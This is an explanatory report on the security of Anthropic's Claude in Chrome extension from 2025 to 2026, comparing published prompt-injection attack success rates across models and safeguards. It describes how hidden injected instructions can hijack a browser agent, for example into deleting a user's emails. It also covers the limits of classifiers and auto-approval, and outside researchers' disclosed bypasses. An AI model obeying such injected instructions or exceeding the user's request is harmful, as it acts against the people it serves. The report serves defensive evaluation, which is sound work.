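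Willison also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks, an objection that is harder for Anthropic to answer. The pilot relied on users to judge whether their setups were sensitive, which sites to trust and which actions to approve. SiliconANGLE pointed out that people tend to dismiss confirmation prompts when they see too many. The testers had volunteered and received warnings, but someone who knows about prompt injection may still not recognise an attack, particularly when the instructions are invisible.

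Anthropic's current guide, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, still holds users responsible for everything Claude does in their browser. It also recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, health-care or government accounts. A separate profile restores some of the isolation that Anthropic recommended to developers, and it doesn't require the user to spot an attack as it happens. But it cannot protect the accounts the user wants Claude to use, such as the mailbox in Anthropic's example.

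## From 1,000 users to every paid plan, November 2025 to 2026

Anthropic kept the pilot at 1,000 people for three weeks. It gave access to 10,000 Max subscribers on 16 September 2025 and to the rest of the Max waitlist on 29 September, according to its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, which use the extension's later name. On 24 November, Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to everyone on the Max plan. It extended the beta to all paid plans, including Pro, Team and Enterprise, on 18 December. The extension became generally available on 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began.

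At the start of the pilot, Anthropic said it wanted attack success rates much closer to zero before making the extension more widely available. Its notes on the two September expansions list new features but no new safeguards or attack rates. Access was still limited to volunteers from a waitlist, so the expansions did not clearly break the promise. But at least ten times as many people now had an agent whose only published attack success rate with safeguards was 11.2%.

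Claude also gained more freedom as the number of users grew. By the end of September it could work in several tabs at once and keep working after the user switched tabs. The November version added scheduled tasks and an option called "Follow a plan", which lets Claude carry out a plan without asking again once the user has approved it. From December, administrators of Team and Enterprise accounts could limit the extension to approved sites or turn it off.

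### The November 2025 retest

Anthropic said that better resistance to prompt injection influenced its decision to move the extension to beta. It tested the launch safeguards and improved ones against an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacker adapted as it went and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The rates below are shares of the attacks that Claude encountered.

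| Model | No safeguards | Launch safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The launch safeguards had halved the attack success rate in the pilot's own test. In this test, they cut it by about a fifth for Sonnet 4 and a twentieth for Opus 4.5. Each rate comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, but the small reductions for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 could still be due to chance.

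The most likely reason for the difference is that the pilot's test used a fixed set of 123 cases, while the new attacker could vary its attacks until one worked. The new attacks do not seem to have been stronger in general, since they succeeded less often against an unprotected Sonnet 4 than the pilot's attacks did against the unnamed model in the pilot's test.

The improved safeguards cut the rate by at least 80% for all four models. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 1.4%, and Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default model in October, had the highest, at 2.4%.

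As with computer use, these percentages understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure was probably lower because successes tend to cluster in a few scenarios. Anthropic did not publish the share of environments in which the attacker succeeded at least once, but it cautioned that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

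### Training, classifiers and red-teaming

Anthropic described three lines of work on prompt injection. In one, it used reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude during training for identifying injections in simulated web pages and refusing to comply with them, even when they seemed authoritative or urgent.

Anthropic also improved the classifiers that scan untrusted content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements such as buttons. It improved how Claude responds to the classifiers' warnings as well.

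The remaining work was human red-teaming. Anthropic's own team continuously attacks the browser agent, and the company takes part in outside competitions. Anthropic has found that human researchers are consistently better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

The retest gives a rough idea of how much the first two contributed. With the launch safeguards in place, switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 lowered the rate from 10.7% to 7.6%. Keeping Sonnet 4 but switching to the improved safeguards lowered it to 2.0%, so most of the gain came from the safeguards. Training may explain why Opus 4.5 did better than the other models, but Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant on its own than Sonnet 4. The contribution of red-teaming cannot be separated, because the attacks it uncovers help improve both the models and the classifiers.

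### Automatic approval and the remaining restrictions

When the extension became generally available, Claude also became able to act without the user approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension uses the same mechanism as Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions such as opening a new website or typing into a page and blocks any that don't match the user's request.

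During the pilot, Claude acted without most confirmations only if users chose an experimental option. Automatic approval is now the default in the version of the side panel that runs as a Claude Cowork session, though users can return to manual approval.

A check of this kind might have stopped the pilot's mailbox attack, because a classifier could detect that the user never asked Claude to delete her emails. Attacks are harder to detect when the user's request is vague. Someone who tells Claude to tidy an inbox may well want some messages deleted, so an attacker's instruction to delete emails could look like part of that request.

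Several restrictions from the pilot remain. Claude cannot open adult sites or known sources of pirated content. It also asks before certain irreversible or costly actions, such as buying something or sharing personal data, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Anthropic no longer blocks financial sites outright. Claude can open them with the user's permission but still may not trade stocks or make investments. On Enterprise plans, the extension is off until an administrator turns it on.

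Anthropic still advises people to start with trusted sites and to avoid using the extension for financial, legal or medical matters. The company promotes the extension as a way for Claude to use internal dashboards and vendor portals, but its safety guide strongly advises against using it in work accounts with sensitive company data, which many internal dashboards contain. The guide also lists entering sensitive information both as an action Claude must confirm and as one it must never take.

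### The August 2026 results

Anthropic said its defences gave it the confidence to make the extension generally available. On Anthropic's original browser test, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. Anthropic retired the test because its results could no longer show improvement.

The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Among attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Opus 4.5 with no safeguards and 16.7% with the probes available in November 2025. The rate for Opus 5 without safeguards was 3.8%. With current probes and the action classifier, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

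Opus 4.5 with its November safeguards therefore has two published rates, 1.4% and 16.7%. Both can be correct because they measure resistance to different attacks. The November attacker combined known techniques, while the later test used attacks that people had found while working against a newer model. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 without extended thinking in November and with it in August.

The safeguards account for most of the difference between the two rates. Without them, the success rate against Opus 4.5 roughly doubled from one test to the other, from 8.0% to 17.6%, while the rate with them rose about twelvefold. The safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in November, but only about a twentieth in the harder test.

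The launch safeguards also did well in the test Anthropic published with them and poorly in the next one, which is a reason for caution about the zeros of August 2026.

There are also reasons to expect the newer protections to last longer. Opus 5 resists most of the harder attacks without added safeguards, and the action classifier checks for departures from the user's request, which an attacker cannot avoid just by rewording the injection. But Anthropic did not report how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions in the browser, and a classifier can reach a 0% attack success rate by blocking too much.

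### Browser figures in the system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and its earlier card for Opus 4.8 appear to describe the same harder test. It consists of 129 web environments that Anthropic kept out of the models' training, with ten attempts in each. A program checks whether each attack succeeded.

For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, Anthropic first reported an attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The later card repeats the 31.5% but gives a rate of 0.08% in auto mode, which combines probes with the action classifier. That rate is one success in 1,290 attempts, or 0.078%. It is almost certainly the source of the "less than 0.08%" in Anthropic's safety guide. The 0.5% and 0.08% are results for the same model with different safeguards.

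The Opus 5 card also includes results from a benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan, other AI developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and the use of other software tools. The 1,130 attacks came from contestants trying to hijack leading models, and Anthropic selected ones that worked on several models.

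In the table below, the browser figures are shares of all attempts. The Gray Swan figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model, with extended thinking | Browser test, no safeguards | Browser test, auto mode | Gray Swan benchmark, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
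| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 0% | 5.9% |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on both tests, but the other models' results varied by test. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four in the browser and the least resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark. Mythos 5 did well on the benchmark, but nearly a third of the browser attacks on it succeeded when it had no safeguards. A model's good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another.

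Part of the explanation may be that the red-teamers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on other models. Such attacks work best on models that share Opus 4.7's weaknesses, and Anthropic acknowledged that they may miss weaknesses specific to other models. The attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7 40.0% of the time, more than twice the rate for the older Opus 4.5.

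For the same reason, the figures from 2025 and 2026 do not form a single trend line. Anthropic replaced the attacks whenever its models became too good at resisting them, so the rate could jump even though no model had become weaker. It also changed other conditions. Turning on extended thinking, for example, raised the rate for an unprotected Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%. It would therefore be wrong to read steady progress into the pilot's 11.2%, November's 1.4% and August's 0%, or a collapse into the figures for Opus 4.5 alone.

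Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and they show that newer models are not always more resistant. With extended thinking and no safeguards, Mythos 5 had a rate of 29.7%, about five times the 5.9% of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Auto mode reduced Mythos 5's rate to zero, so nearly all of that model's protection came from the safeguards.

Even though no attack succeeded in the 129 environments, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of similar ones. The tested attacks also predate Opus 5, so the result does not show how auto mode would fare against people trying to defeat it.

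Anthropic had come closer to that kind of test with Opus 4.8, when it ran a one-week contest with Gray Swan that offered prizes for successful attacks. Four of the twelve scenarios involved browsers. But the contestants attacked Claude without the safeguards used in Anthropic's products, so the contest measured only the models' own resistance.

Outside researchers disclosed flaws in the extension in July and September 2026 that these attack success rates do not measure. The firm Manifold Security had reported the two July flaws to Anthropic on 21 May, and both remained eight updates later, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. Anthropic closed both reports, saying that it already knew of one flaw and that nothing outside its own systems could reach the other, which independent researchers dispute, according to Techlicious' *Claude for Chrome flaw lets rogue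 extension read Gmail*.

### The pause on new models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced restrictions on the models themselves. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse classifiers improved. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model until it could do more testing. Existing models remained available, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier.

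Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model so that Anthropic could improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted this delay.

When Anthropic limited Claude for Chrome to 1,000 people, it restricted only one way of using Claude. Developers could still build their own browser agents through Anthropic's API. Holding back a model is a broader restriction because it keeps the model's new abilities out of every public product.

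The two measures also suit different dangers. Limiting a product to a small group of careful users reduces the harm from prompt injection. Misuse classifiers are meant to stop users who are attackers themselves, and a single attacker with access to a powerful model may cause a disaster. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how they are tested by the developer.

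The disadvantage is that Anthropic gives up most of what it could learn from public use of the new model. To judge whether the classifiers are ready, it has to rely mainly on its own tests, outside evaluations and attempts to misuse the models it has already released.
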